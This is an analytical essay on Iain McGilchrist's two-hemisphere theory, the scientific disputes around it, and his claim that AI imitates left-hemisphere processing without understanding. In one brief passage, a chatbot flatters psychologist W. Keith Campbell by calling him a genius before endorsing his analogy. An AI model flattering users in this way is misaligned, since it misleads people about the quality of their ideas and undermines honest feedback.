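# Iain McGilchrist on AI as left-hemisphere thinking without understanding

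## McGilchrist's theory of the two hemispheres

Iain McGilchrist (born 1953) is a British psychiatrist, philosopher and former literary scholar, best known for his view that the two halves of the human brain attend to the world in different ways. Since 2022 he has applied this view to artificial intelligence, arguing that systems such as ChatGPT do what the left hemisphere does, without understanding anything. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

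McGilchrist studied English at Oxford before he turned to medicine. He won a Prize Fellowship at All Souls College and published *Against Criticism* (1982), which First Things' *Iain McGilchrist's New Era* describes as, in effect, a resignation letter from literary academia. In a 2011 talk, *Can the divided brain tell us anything*, he recalled his complaint that critics made explicit what a poem leaves implicit, and lost the poem in doing so. He retrained as a doctor and in 1990, at the Maudsley Hospital in London, heard the psychiatrist John Cutting lecture on the right hemisphere. Cutting had found that patients with damage there lost their feel for the unique and the implicit, meaning whatever people convey without stating it, as in tone, metaphor or humour. McGilchrist later spent a year on brain-imaging research at Johns Hopkins. He published *The Master and His Emissary* in 2009 and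 the 1,579-page *The Matter with Things* in 2021.

### Two kinds of attention

McGilchrist distinguishes the brain's two hemispheres by how they attend. Both take part in everything a person does, so asking what each one does reveals little difference between them. He thinks the popular view, which puts language and reason on the left and pictures and emotion on the right, is badly mistaken.

McGilchrist's standard example is a bird looking for seeds among grit. To pick out a seed before a rival does, the bird needs narrow, exact attention to something it already recognises as food. It also needs broad, sustained attention that is not fixed on anything in particular, or it would miss predators, as well as its own mate and young. McGilchrist argues that a single mass of neurons could hardly manage both at once, and that evolution has therefore kept the brain in two halves, connected enough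 to cooperate but separate enough to work differently. Birds tend to examine food with the right eye, which feeds the left hemisphere, and to watch for predators with the left eye, which feeds the right hemisphere.

McGilchrist calls what narrow attention does "apprehension", from the Latin for holding on to something, and what broad attention does "comprehension", from the Latin for holding things together. In humans the left hemisphere controls the right hand and most of speech. He regards both as means of grasping, because the hand takes hold of a tool and a word pins down a thing so that people can make plans about it.

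The theory then takes a larger step. Attention, for McGilchrist, does more than select from a scene that is already there. How people attend affects what they find, and two opposed kinds of attention will therefore give two different experienced worlds. McGilchrist (2019), in *Cerebral lateralization and religion*, listed seventeen differences between them, among them these:

| Left-hemisphere attention | Right-hemisphere attention |
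|---|---|
| Favours the familiar and the central | Picks up the new and the peripheral |
| Finds separate parts, put together like bricks | Finds wholes, with everything connected |
| Narrows down to a certainty | Keeps rival possibilities open |
| Fixes things | Follows change and flow |
| Sorts by general category | Recognises the unique individual |
| Takes words literally and out of context | Takes in metaphor, irony, jokes and tone of voice |
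| Suits tools and machines | Suits living things, bodies and faces |
| Comes with unreasonable optimism | Comes with realism, tending to pessimism |

McGilchrist calls these seventeen points an arbitrary number of sidelights on one contrast, not separate discoveries. He often describes that contrast as the difference between a map and the country it represents. A map is useful because it leaves out nearly everything, and it misleads only when someone mistakes it for the country. Left-hemisphere attention produces this kind of representation, while right-hemisphere attention gives us the thing as it is present in experience before anyone has classified it.

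The title of the 2009 book comes from a fable that McGilchrist half-remembers from Nietzsche, which illustrates the same point. A wise ruler cannot attend to every part of his domain and knows he should not try, so he trains emissaries to act for him. The cleverest of them comes to despise his master and seizes power, and the domain falls into ruin. The master represents the right hemisphere and the emissary the left. McGilchrist insists that the emissary is indispensable. A pianist who loves a sonata must still break it into fingerings and awkward bars, which is work for the left hemisphere, and must then stop thinking about them to play. In his view, things go wrong when people analyse the parts and never return to the whole.

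### The evidence from damaged and suppressed hemispheres

McGilchrist often writes that a hemisphere "believes" or "wants" something. He says this is shorthand for what people believe or want when they rely on that hemisphere. Much of his evidence comes from people who had to rely on one hemisphere. Some had a stroke, tumour or injury on one side of the brain. Others had their hemispheres surgically disconnected, or volunteered for studies in which researchers briefly suppressed one hemisphere with drugs or a magnetic pulse.

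First Things retells one of the suppression experiments. Researchers gave people a syllogism with a false premise: all monkeys climb trees, the porcupine is a monkey, therefore the porcupine climbs trees. With the left hemisphere suppressed, a subject would object that a porcupine is not a monkey. The same subject accepted the conclusion when the right hemisphere was suppressed and, when the examiner protested, replied that "it's written so on the card". The inference is valid, but the subject no longer checked it against what they knew about porcupines. In another experiment, people with the right hemisphere suppressed looked at paintings. They tried to assign them to a genre or a period but could not tell what the pictures showed, and one person could make out nothing in Monet's *Waterloo Bridge*.

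After a stroke in the right hemisphere, some patients stop attending to the left side of the world. McGilchrist stresses that they miss voices, touches and smells there as well as sights, which suggests that the fault lies in attention and not in the eyes. Some patients also deny that anything is wrong. When asked to lift a paralysed left arm, a patient may say that it is tired or that it belongs to somebody else. Neurologists call this confabulation, which means fluently giving a false account with no intent to deceive.

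*The Matter with Things* covers about twenty-five delusional syndromes, and McGilchrist reports that all but one occur always, or much more often, after damage to the right hemisphere. He agrees with the neuroscientists who have called the left hemisphere frankly delusional. He also claims that IQ depends more on the right hemisphere. His evidence is that patients whose IQ drops after a brain injury are far more likely to have the injury on the right.

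Part of the imbalance in these counts may come from which patients can answer. Left-hemisphere damage often takes away language, and a patient who cannot speak will have trouble reporting a delusion or completing much of an IQ test. A damaged brain also may not show what one half of a healthy brain does. McGilchrist reasonably replies to this second objection that suppression brings out the differences in healthy volunteers at once, and he asks whether anyone supposes they arise from nothing at that moment.

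### What neuroscientists accept and what they dispute

Researchers agree that the hemispheres differ. *The Balance in the Head*, a 2025 review, describes asymmetry as a basic principle of brain organisation, with left-right differences across the animal kingdom and in most aspects of human cognition. The 2026 paper *Hemisphere fingerprinting* reports that in humans, language usually relies more on the left hemisphere, while face processing, spatial processing and one of the brain's attention networks rely more on the right. It also describes the brain's dozen or so large networks as largely symmetric. The size of the differences depends on the measure. A 2021 review, *Interhemispheric co-alteration of brain homotopic regions*, cites work that found connectivity at rest to be more than 95% symmetric, and infers that functional asymmetries are modest at best. *Hemispheric asymmetries in resting-state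 connectivity* (2025) compared two groups, of 102 and 86 people, and found many lateralised regions in both, with modest to moderately large effects.

McGilchrist is not persuaded by arguments that the hemispheres are similar. In *A response to commentators*, his 2019 answer to several critics, he remarks that anyone describing the difference between Albert Einstein and Donald Trump would gain little by listing what they have in common. This is a good answer to people who deny that the hemispheres differ, but it leaves open whether the differences are large enough to support the claims he bases on them.

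Brain imaging has done most damage to the idea that people are left-brained or right-brained, which McGilchrist does not claim. In *An Evaluation of the Left-Brain vs. Right-Brain Hypothesis*, Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013) used resting scans of 1,011 people aged seven to 29 to test whether a person with strongly lateralised connections in one part of the brain tends to have them on the same side elsewhere. On this measure, they found no sign that individuals favour a left-brain or right-brain network overall. Jeff Anderson, who led the work, told University of Utah Health that lateralisation seems to vary "connection by connection". McGilchrist, in *Hemisphere Theory*, a page on his website, also calls the old pop psychology largely false, but complains that people think its failure debunked the whole subject.

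The result is more awkward for his claim that the left hemisphere has taken over in some cultures, if he means that one whole side comes to prevail in the people who live in them. *Evidence for a compensatory relationship between left- and right-lateralized brain networks* (2025) measured seventeen networks and found that people with stronger left lateralisation in one tend to have stronger right lateralisation in another. The same study also gives him some support, because it found a division similar to the one in his example of the bird and its seed. Part of the dorsal attention network, which neuroscientists associate with directing attention at a chosen target, leaned left, while part of the ventral attention network, which they associate with noticing the unexpected, leaned right.

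The sharpest scientific criticism comes from Michael Spezio, a psychologist and neuroscientist at Scripps College in California. In 2019 he assessed the theory in the journal *Religion, Brain & Behavior* and called it, at worst, "a set of easily falsified claims". In 2026, after McGilchrist gave the Boyle Lecture, a London lecture on science and religion, Spezio argued in *The Boyle Lectures and the Brain* that neither scans nor lesions support the theory's central claims. His main example is metaphor, which McGilchrist assigns to the right hemisphere. Cardillo, McQuire and Chatterjee (2018) looked for patients who had lost metaphor selectively, and every one they found had damage in the left hemisphere. Huang and colleagues (2023) pooled thirty scanning studies with 480 participants and found that metaphor activated five regions, all in the left hemisphere.

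McGilchrist had answered similar criticism in 2019. He objected that many experiments test clichés, which are no longer living metaphors and which he would expect the left hemisphere to handle. He cited a study in which "rainclouds are pregnant ghosts" engaged the right hemisphere and "babies are angels" the left, in the same people. He also pointed to a pooled analysis whose researchers thought that right-sided activity was more widely scattered, so that it overlapped less from study to study and faded when they combined the results. Something similar could have happened in the analysis by Huang and colleagues, but not with Cardillo's patients, and McGilchrist relies most on lesion evidence. He described the lesion evidence for metaphor on the right as "extensive, consistent and compelling", but it is no longer consistent. Fraser Watts, a psychologist and theologian who replied to Spezio,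 thinks that lesion data in general still support McGilchrist and that the metaphor study means the theory needs refining, which seems about right.

Both men overstate their criticisms of each other's use of evidence. Spezio accuses McGilchrist of dismissing brain scans and giving lesions special weight, yet *A response to commentators* cites plenty of imaging and endorses a combination of methods. McGilchrist in turn accuses Spezio of picking a handful of counter-examples. He has a point about whether the narrow/broad contrast holds for parts and wholes, because Spezio had relied on a single study of hearing in 24 women. The researchers themselves affirmed that, in vision, the left hemisphere favours local detail and the right favours the global pattern.

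McGilchrist and his critics also disagree about what could count against the theory. Spezio objects that McGilchrist never defines his "manners of attention" in a way that anyone could measure. McGilchrist replies that his critics start from a function and look for its place in the brain, whereas he starts from a hemisphere and tries to characterise it. He adds that a few exceptions do not refute a generalisation, just as men are taller than women on average even though many women are taller than many men. That is fair, but the comparison works because everyone knows how to measure height. Some of his claims about the hemispheres can be tested, and the evidence has been good for parts and wholes and mixed for metaphor, but no experiment has measured "presence".

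### From attention to worlds, and from worlds to history

The philosopher Daniel De Haan objected to McGilchrist's claim that each hemisphere has a world of its own. He argued that experiences, goals and values belong only to the whole person, and that it is a mistake to attribute them to half a brain. McGilchrist answered that this rule about parts and wholes suits clocks better than organisms, and that neuroscientists who spent years with split-brain patients, including Roger Sperry, came to speak of two separate minds. Their testimony is good evidence about surgically divided brains, but by McGilchrist's own account the two worlds fuse below awareness in an intact brain, where their existence is inferred from how people behave when one hemisphere fails.

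McGilchrist extends the theory to the history of the West. In 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that he sees the same pattern in Athens from the sixth century BC, in Rome, and in Europe from the Renaissance. Each time, he argues, the arts and sciences flourished together at first, then a rigid left-hemisphere outlook crowded out the right hemisphere's, and decline set in. Arnold, one of his critics in 2019, objected that facts about the brain could not explain anything like the rise of Calvinism. "Of course not," McGilchrist replied. He said that the Reformation had many causes, and that he claimed only to recognise in it a pattern that hemisphere differences make intelligible. In 2011, however, he had made a stronger claim, telling an audience that the battle between the hemispheres "explains the shape of the history of ideas in the West". The weaker claim is easier to defend,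 but neurology gives it little support, since a historian could notice the same pattern without knowing about the hemispheres.

The writer Tommy Blanchard accused McGilchrist of going far beyond the neurological facts. In his post *The laziness of the left hemisphere mindset*, McGilchrist replied that he was guilty if that meant thinking about what the facts imply, and that Galileo and Darwin had done the same. The post also reprints an essay by Matt Whiteley, a sympathetic reader, who observes that McGilchrist's case against letting narrow attention dominate would still stand even if everything he says about hemisphere specialisation were false. It would then be an account of two ways of thinking, with the hemispheres as a metaphor. Watts similarly suggests that readers may treat the theory as cognitive psychology and leave the neuroscience open. McGilchrist continues to defend the neuroscience.

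## The comparison between AI and the left hemisphere

McGilchrist presented his theory to the AI industry on 12 October 2022, as the keynote speaker at World Summit AI in Amsterdam. His twenty-five-minute talk drew on *The Matter with Things*, according to *AI World Summit 2022 Dr Iain McGilchrist on Artificial Intelligence*, a page on his website, Channel McGilchrist. In March 2024 he published his main written account of the comparison, the essay *Resist the Machine Apocalypse*, in First Things. Mind Matters' *Is AI the Triumph of Left-Brained Thinking?* (2024) reports that the essay began as the Amsterdam lecture. The core of its argument is therefore older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released seven weeks after the lecture. The essay discusses automated phone lines, surveillance in China and plans to merge people with machines, but never mentions ChatGPT or language models.

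In the essay, he also renames AI "artificial information-processing". He had already used this name in Amsterdam, as a blogger noted in Psybertron's *McGilchrist & Natural Information Processing*. The blogger objected that living brains process information too. A reader replied that McGilchrist must have meant to stress the noun, because he thinks intelligence is more than information-processing. The reader is surely right, but also complained that McGilchrist had made the correction in the lecture without explaining it. He explains it little better in the essay. The new name settles nothing until he says what intelligence adds to information-processing, a question he took up in January 2026 in *Wisdom, intelligence and AI*, a talk for the Scientific and Medical Network.

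### How his language changed

In the essay, McGilchrist says fairly cautiously that one could in many respects regard AI as doing the left hemisphere's work, alarmingly fast and all over the world. In his best-known version of the comparison, he says more bluntly that AI is the left hemisphere on steroids. That remark comes from an interview and is reported in Dakota Digital Academy's *Rebalancing Our Brain*, an undated article by one of his two interviewers. The article does not put the remark in quotation marks, so the exact wording may not be McGilchrist's.

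McGilchrist was harsher still in *The Sovereignty of Truth*, a lecture at the Royal Institution in London on 26 October 2024, where he called AI a parasite that "has ripped off human creativity" and can only imitate it. In December 2025 he spoke with Jonathan Pageau, an icon carver and writer on religious symbolism, in *Artificial Intelligence, Possession, and Mental Illness* (Pageau, 2025). Pageau titled one part of their conversation "AI: The Modern Sorcerer's Apprentice". McGilchrist had used the same image in *First Things*, where the apprentice knows the spell that sets things moving but not how to stop them.

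McGilchrist (2026) made the most detailed comparison in April 2026, in *Boyle Lecture 2026—God, the Brain, and the Nature of Truth*. The next month he gave two lectures on AI at a symposium in Savannah, Georgia, and debated Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist who looks for simple computational rules beneath the complexity of nature. According to Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul 2026* (2026), McGilchrist replied that there is more to reality than computation.

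### The comparison trait by trait

McGilchrist starts from what he calls tokens, meaning words, categories and other stand-ins for experience. People who rely on the left hemisphere handle these tokens, while the right hemisphere keeps people in touch with the experience itself, through the body and the deeper emotions. He thinks AI has only the tokens. (Engineers also call the pieces of text in a language model "tokens", but this is a coincidence and doesn't support the comparison.) On his own view, AI should be worse off than the left hemisphere, because it has neither a life nor a body, as he told The Great Simplification. A patient with a damaged right hemisphere still has a body and a past, and learned the word "rain" partly by getting wet.

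He also says that AI, like the left hemisphere, has no sense of the bigger picture or of how context changes things. For him, context includes what people leave unsaid and the scale on which they do something. In the Boyle Lecture he complains that people assume more of a good thing must always be better. He adds that machines can deal only with categories, so a unique person becomes an interchangeable example of a type. His evidence is everyday experience of automated services, such as computer systems that send people round in closed loops and then report "Oops, something went wrong". Most people will recognise this, but such systems usually follow menus that somebody wrote in advance, so their failures do not show that every kind of AI must force unusual cases into standard categories.

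McGilchrist also describes the left hemisphere as living in a "hall of mirrors", where its own theory counts for more than any evidence from the senses, as with the subject who accepted that porcupines climb trees because the card said so. Eisenstein, in *In conversation with Dr. Iain McGilchrist*, quotes him applying the image directly to AI systems. In the Boyle Lecture, McGilchrist calls both the left hemisphere's realm and AI self-referring and unable to get outside themselves to see their limits. In 2024 he described a loop that runs through society as well, in which AI imitates what people have made and feeds it back to them, and someone who searches for a person's picture may get an AI-generated image before a real photograph. This loop is a separate problem because, even if engineers gave AI systems cameras and instruments for checking their output against the world, people could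 still end up checking that output only against more AI output.

In the Boyle Lecture, McGilchrist also compares AI with the left hemisphere on calculation. He says that the left hemisphere calculates faster and more accurately than the right, in language as well as mathematics, but is worse at estimating answers and at grasping the overall meaning of what somebody has said. He takes this as a sign that the left hemisphere does not understand what it is doing. A person who multiplies 19 by 21, gets 3,990 and sees nothing wrong has followed a procedure without any sense that the answer should be near 400. McGilchrist says that AI also carries out known procedures much faster than people can, and that this has nothing to do with intelligence. However, he gives no example of an AI that calculates well and estimates badly. He can cite findings about estimation in the hemispheres, but his argument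 about AI relies on the resemblance he is trying to establish.

In comparing AI to the left hemisphere, McGilchrist puts the most weight on power. He borrows a ranking of values from the German philosopher Max Scheler, with utility, pleasure and power at the bottom, then qualities such as courage and generosity, then beauty, goodness and truth, and the holy at the top. In 2024 he said that the left hemisphere values only utility and power. In the Boyle Lecture he allowed that it can see that people care about goodness and beauty, but only from the outside, by asking what they are useful for, and he said that AI is in the same condition. In the essay he writes that AI exists "to make things happen, to give us control". But this describes what people want from AI. A hammer also gives people control, and that doesn't mean it values power. If AI serves its owners' purposes, the values that matter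 are the owners', and a hospital may have better ones than a secret police force.

Some of the traits McGilchrist attributes to the left hemisphere have no counterpart in his account of AI. He describes the left hemisphere as quick to anger and prone to disgust and contempt, yet he insists that AI has no emotions at all. An analogy can hold despite a few mismatches like this, but he never explains why the traits that match should count for more than those that don't.

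### False answers and confabulation

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which engineers call hallucination. This clearly resembles the way patients confabulate after damage to the right hemisphere, but McGilchrist does not seem to have made much of the similarity. He writes in First Things that the left hemisphere "makes stuff up when it doesn't know what it's talking about", but he does not connect this with AI's errors, either there or in the Royal Institution lecture or the Boyle Lecture.

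Other people have also compared AI to the left hemisphere. *Confabulators, Persuaders, and Imagination Catalysts*, an article from the American software research company Galois, compares chatbots with a patient who talked about a wife, a yacht and a lake that did not exist. Hugh Brosnahan, a doctoral student in bioethics who works with hemisphere theory, wrote in *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence* that AI, like the isolated left hemisphere, tends toward "delusion, and confabulation". His essay is on McGilchrist's website, so McGilchrist presumably has no great objection to it. The psychologist W. Keith Campbell arrived at a similar idea from his own conversations with chatbots. In *Intelligence, Large Language Models, and the Left Hemisphere*, he described them as "a rogue left hemisphere" that had jumped onto silicon. He tried the idea out on a chatbot, which is a weak test.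 It called him a genius, and when he told it to stop flattering him, it said that the analogy was decent, especially the part about confabulation.

McGilchrist's argument doesn't depend on the connection. In his view, even an AI that never made a factual mistake would have only a representation of the world. Fewer hallucinations would therefore weaken Brosnahan's version of the comparison but leave McGilchrist's largely unaffected.

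### Three claims that need separate evidence

McGilchrist tends not to distinguish between three claims. He says that AI resembles the left hemisphere, that a left-hemisphere culture produced it, and that it is making that culture more extreme. Any one of these could be true even if the others were false.

The resemblance holds only if AI has the traits McGilchrist lists and his list describes something real, whether that is half a brain or only a style of thinking. The resemblance must also be distinctive. A dictionary contains only symbols, and a tax form ignores context and sorts people into categories. If every written record resembles the left hemisphere, we learn little about AI in particular from the comparison. McGilchrist might not mind, since he sees bureaucracy as a product of the same outlook, but his complaint would then be about a much older and larger group of tools.

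McGilchrist's account of where AI came from depends on his history of the West. In September 2023 he discussed the roots of the world's crises at Merton College, Oxford, with the psychologist John Vervaeke and Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about risks to civilisation. In the transcript, *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis* (McGilchrist, Vervaeke and Schmachtenberger, 2023), he blames a belief that spread from about the end of the seventeenth century, that people could understand everything as mechanism. He also blames the growth of capitalism and of empires, which encouraged people to think in global generalisations. He compares people to someone who buys a radio, finds a couple of good channels and after a while listens to only one, and does not claim that brains themselves have changed much. By 2026 he was describing AI as one of the left hemisphere's tools, and perhaps its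 greatest and last push for unlimited power.

For that to be right, this outlook would have to explain the invention of AI better than ordinary motives such as profit, curiosity and rivalry between states do. McGilchrist would probably answer that profit and rivalry are themselves left-hemisphere motives, but this makes the claim very hard to refute. His own Boyle Lecture also weakens the claim, because he says there that most great scientific breakthroughs come in moments of insight, which he associates with the right hemisphere. If so, the right hemisphere presumably helped to invent AI.

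Brosnahan suggests a more specific way that the culture could shape the machine. He argues that anyone who models the mind has to make it explicit and abstract, and so ends up modelling the left hemisphere's version of it. This argument fits the AI of the 1980s well, because people wrote its rules by hand. Whether it fits language models is less clear, because nobody writes out what they learn.

McGilchrist's warnings depend most on the remaining claim, that AI makes the culture more extreme. He thinks modern city life already looks so much like the left hemisphere's picture of the world that people who check the picture against experience find it confirmed. The Dakota Digital Academy article calls this a feedback loop that has been running for centuries. In 2024 McGilchrist said that big business and bureaucracy spread the left-hemisphere mentality, "which AI now hardens up". In 2026 he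 told The Great Simplification that AI encourages people to equate manipulating information with thinking and knowing.

Researchers could test this by following heavy and light users of AI over several years to see whether the heavy users' attention narrows or they get worse at picking up what other people leave unsaid. McGilchrist cites no such study. When the podcast's host asked him what AI will do to people's brains, he pointed to findings about children and teenagers who use phones and social media. Those findings may be suggestive, but they are about a different technology, and a change in the brain is not necessarily a shift towards the left hemisphere. His Dakota interviewer was unsure which way the effect would go. The interviewer expected language models to supply mechanistic explanations on demand, because their training text contains so many of them, but also wondered whether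 the models might convey the implicit meaning in poems and sacred writings and so lead people back to the sacred.

### The dangers and uses he sees

McGilchrist writes in First Things that "humans are certainly becoming more like machines" because they have to deal with machines all day. Someone who finally reaches a human being by phone often finds that this person must follow a script and might as well be a computer. McGilchrist fears that if AI becomes the standard for human behaviour, people may begin to see one another much as people with schizophrenia often do, as lifeless or mechanical. In his view, people with schizophrenia have an overactive left hemisphere and an underactive right one. The psychiatrist R. D. Laing described a patient who would tell his wife an ordinary joke and take her laughter as proof that she was a robot. The case is disturbing, but it concerns one man who was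 ill before chatbots existed, and it tells us little about how healthy people will respond to them.

McGilchrist also warns against leaving important decisions to AI. He argues that all decisions that affect humans are moral decisions, and that morality is more than calculation. In his view, every situation has its own history and unspoken meanings, and acting well takes a virtuous mind as well as rules. Taken literally, this argument would rule out software for almost any decision, even setting a bus timetable, since that also affects humans. It is much more persuasive for decisions such as whether to free a prisoner, who can reasonably expect somebody to consider their case as a whole.

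Other dangers in the essay do not depend on the hemispheres. People may lose their skills and jobs to machines, and then be helpless in a long power cut or a war. Governments may monitor everyone's speech, purchases and facial expressions, and a regime with good enough AI could crush all resistance and last for ever. More recently, McGilchrist told The Great Simplification that AI is among the enemies of people's freedom to choose. The second of his Savannah lectures, Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul with Iain McGilchrist* (2026), was about AI and cognitive freedom.

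McGilchrist's most quoted image has changed slightly as he has repeated it. In the essay he says that AI will do good only if wisdom grows as fast as technical know-how, and that otherwise progress is like "putting machine guns in the hands of toddlers". At the Royal Institution he dropped the condition and said that AI is like this, because wisdom is plummeting while power grows. He offered no measure of wisdom, and the essay's conditional claim is easier to accept.

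The essay ends with the seemingly contradictory advice that people must stay in control of machines and must give up control to succeed with AI. McGilchrist means that institutions should stop managing people so closely. Research funders, for instance, should choose people with insight and give them time, instead of repeatedly asking how many papers they have published.

On those terms he thinks AI could be an enormous help. It might find ways to reduce the pollution of the seas or generate power with less damage, and it could solve specific technical problems in medicine, "while keeping as far as possible out of our daily lives". By October 2024 he was less generous, saying that AI could help only by taking over tedious work and was failing even at that. He argued that if AI were really transforming healthcare, life expectancy would be rising, but life expectancy depends on too many other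 things for this to show much. In the same lecture he offered a more useful test, which is that whether AI is good depends on why people use it, how those who deal with it experience it, and how far they let it intervene. A system that helps chemists clean up the sea would probably pass, and the automated phone line would not.

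## Whether a machine can understand

McGilchrist's claim that AI understands nothing does not depend on the hemispheres. A reader could reject everything he says about the brain and still accept the argument. He has never set it out in steps, but it seems to run as follows:

1. To understand something is to grasp what it implies as well as what it states, in a context that is always human.
2. This takes a body, feelings and relationships, along with suffering and the knowledge that one will die.
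3. A machine has none of these.
4. So a machine does not understand, however good its output.

In the Boyle Lecture, McGilchrist said that an intelligent being must "read between" the lines and find its place among several possibilities to judge well. He explained what intelligence requires most clearly in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Iain McGilchrist, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin #3*, a conversation with the biologist Michael Levin and with Richard Watson, who studies evolution. He said that intelligence requires understanding, and that understanding means having feelings, appreciating history and context, and "having a body and knowing that you're going to die". In the Boyle Lecture, he also named love and suffering as sources of human meaning. According to Ralston College, he argued in the first of his Savannah lectures that intelligence relies on much that is unconscious or intuitive,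 and that suffering requires a body.

McGilchrist describes experiential understanding, a grasp of meaning that needs a conscious, embodied being living among others. Many of his opponents use "understanding" to mean functional understanding, the ability to use information correctly and flexibly in new situations. A doctor who recognises a rare disease from an odd set of symptoms has functional understanding of it. McGilchrist would probably add that she doesn't fully understand illness until she has been ill herself or has sat with someone who was.

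The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is too strong even by his own standards. In the same conversation he said that animals understand things, think and have rituals, and that they are truly intelligent. When Watson asked whether he would have more compassion for a cockroach than for ChatGPT, he said yes. A cockroach presumably doesn't know that it will die, and its context is not human. So the items on his list cannot all be necessary for every kind of understanding. He more likely means that human understanding draws on all of them, and that any understanding at all needs some experience. The argument still works on this reading, but it relies almost entirely on the claim that machines experience nothing.

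### Music, Paris and infinity

At the Royal Institution in October 2024, McGilchrist ranked data lowest, then explanation, then understanding, with wisdom at the top. Data mean nothing, he said, until a conscious being puts them in context. An explanation shows how one event leads to another, which is valuable but isn't understanding. He said he could explain how harmonics work and how composers write to somebody who doesn't understand music, and that person would be no nearer to understanding it. In his view, understanding requires intuition and imagination, and wisdom requires them even more.

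The music example is convincing because hearing something in the music is most of what people mean by understanding it. Understanding may not always work this way. An engineer who can explain why one bridge fell down and predict which others will fall seems to understand the failure already, and it is hard to say what else understanding it would require.

McGilchrist supports the ranking with a distinction that French makes and English does not. He knows (*savoir*) that Paris is the capital of France, but he also knows Paris (*connaître*), because he lived there for three years. A language model trained on every book about the city would have only the first kind of knowledge. But people understand many things they have never encountered. A good historian today may understand ancient Rome better than most of the people who lived there. McGilchrist could fairly reply that the historian has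 lived in a city, has been hungry, jealous and bereaved, and uses this experience to make sense of the Romans. If so, understanding needs some experience to draw on, though not experience of the thing itself, and the Paris example doesn't show that a machine has none.

In his Boyle Lecture, McGilchrist uses an image of infinity to answer people who think that AI only has to get better. An inch stretched to any number of trillions of miles, he says, is no closer to infinity than it was at the start, and an ever better simulation of reality likewise gets no closer to being real. He is right about the inch, since an infinite distance always remains. However, he also says that a simulation can approach reality "asymptotically", which implies that it does get closer. If someone adds a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, the total never reaches 1, but each addition halves the gap. The analogy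 works only if improving a machine is like stretching the inch, which is what he needs to prove.

A lot also depends on what the machine simulates. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a computer that simulates a chess player has really played chess. Functional understanding looks much more like chess, where the simulation does the real thing, though experiential understanding may well be like rain.

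McGilchrist also appeals to etymology. He says the "under" in "understanding" keeps an old sense of "among", as in the German *unter Freunden*, "among friends", and that "intelligence" comes from the Latin for reading between or among. This proves very little, because etymology can show what earlier speakers associated with understanding, but not whether they were right or whether a machine could have it. The Latin verb *legere* can also mean to choose, and computers routinely choose among options. The German for "understand", *verstehen*, contains no "among", yet German speakers presumably understand in the same way as everyone else. Similarly, "hysteria" comes from the Greek word for the womb, but psychiatrists would not now treat that origin as evidence about the condition.

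### Judging by results

People usually judge understanding by what somebody can do. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions sets a problem the pupil hasn't seen. Nobody can inspect another person's experience anyway. An essay in Aeon gives the boldest version of this view, that any machine able to pass itself off as a mind is one.

McGilchrist replies that good output does not prove understanding. He told Levin and Watson that a machine could quickly produce 300 words on his latest book, and that the result "wasn't a bad stab, but it's not intelligence". He has a point, since a recording of a great pianist can be flawless without understanding anything. But a recording cannot respond to a request that nobody foresaw, and understanding in the functional sense requires that ability.

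His reply also conflicts with his complaint, on the same podcast, that automated services can't understand context or anything implicit. He plainly took this as evidence about machines. But if no performance, however good, counts as evidence of understanding, then bad performances shouldn't count as evidence against it. If he counts machines' failures as evidence, he must also count their successes, even if only as weak evidence.

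Critics of language models often say that a system that only predicts the next token cannot understand what it writes. Blauvelt (2023), a member of the forum on McGilchrist's website, asked how much of human talk is also prediction. Listeners guess where a speaker's sentence will go, which is part of why jokes can surprise them, and he suspected that people do the same with the talk in their own heads. He suggested that the trouble McGilchrist finds in the left hemisphere may be this process going wrong, so that people mistake a plausible prediction for something they actually think.

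McGilchrist does not seem to have answered Blauvelt's point, but he could accept most of it. In his theory the left hemisphere produces most speech, and he would expect it to produce fluent talk that nobody has checked against experience. Blauvelt's point shows that prediction and understanding are compatible, because people do both, but not that prediction is enough for understanding.

### Levin's spectrum and Wolfram's computation

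Levin is a difficult opponent for McGilchrist because they agree on so much. Both believe that mind is older than life, and both dislike the idea that people are nothing but machines. Levin also agrees that present-day AI lacks what they are looking for, but they disagree about whether anything people make could ever have it. In an interview with Thought Economics, he called a continuum the null hypothesis, meaning the default assumption until evidence counts against it, and said he doesn't find the distinction between living and non-living very interesting. Thought Economics' *All Interviews* also advertises a conversation in which he explains why AI may hide a mind, so he may be less sure about present systems than he was on the podcast.

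On the podcast, Levin gave examples that don't fit either category. His laboratory has hybrids in which living neurons drive a small robot. He also raised the paramecium, a single-celled creature that both he and McGilchrist were willing to credit with experience. He asked McGilchrist to imagine that in a hundred years somebody builds one from scratch, and that it learns to avoid salt and shows stress just as the natural one does. Levin could see no good reason to grant feeling to the natural one and deny it to the built one. He thought drawing that distinction was dangerous, because people might then ignore a being that could suffer.

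McGilchrist answered that whoever did this would only have done "a Lego job" on something nature had made. They would have taken a paramecium apart and put it back together, which would reverse an act of destruction but create nothing. He compared it to a heart transplant, in which the surgeon implants a heart but does not make one. This is a reasonable answer if the parts come from living cells. Levin therefore moved on to experiments in which researchers mix two or three simple chemicals and the mixture does things like running mazes. The scientist who made one such mixture told him that the ingredients were the first three chemicals on the shelf.

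McGilchrist then said that this was not the kind of slippage that worried him and that he would expect such behaviour from the three chemicals. He also conceded that he makes no "hard and fast difference between animacy and inanimacy". He can therefore no longer rule out machine understanding just because machines are not alive, and he needs to say what the three chemicals have that a computer lacks.

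Levin thinks a being we could relate to must share an "existential struggle". It could cease to exist at any moment, and it has to work out for itself what it is and where its body ends. Engineers give today's robots that information from the start, along with as much energy as they need. McGilchrist asked whether such a being wouldn't also need experience, and Levin readily agreed, since he thinks a single cell has it. Under Levin's test, AI fails because of how people currently build it, so a different sort of machine might pass.

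Levin is also a counterexample to McGilchrist's claim in First Things that the belief in sentient machines is the other side of the view that people are really just machines. The two beliefs may often go together, but Levin thinks that people could one day build something with feelings, and he still calls the story that a person is "nothing but a machine" pernicious.

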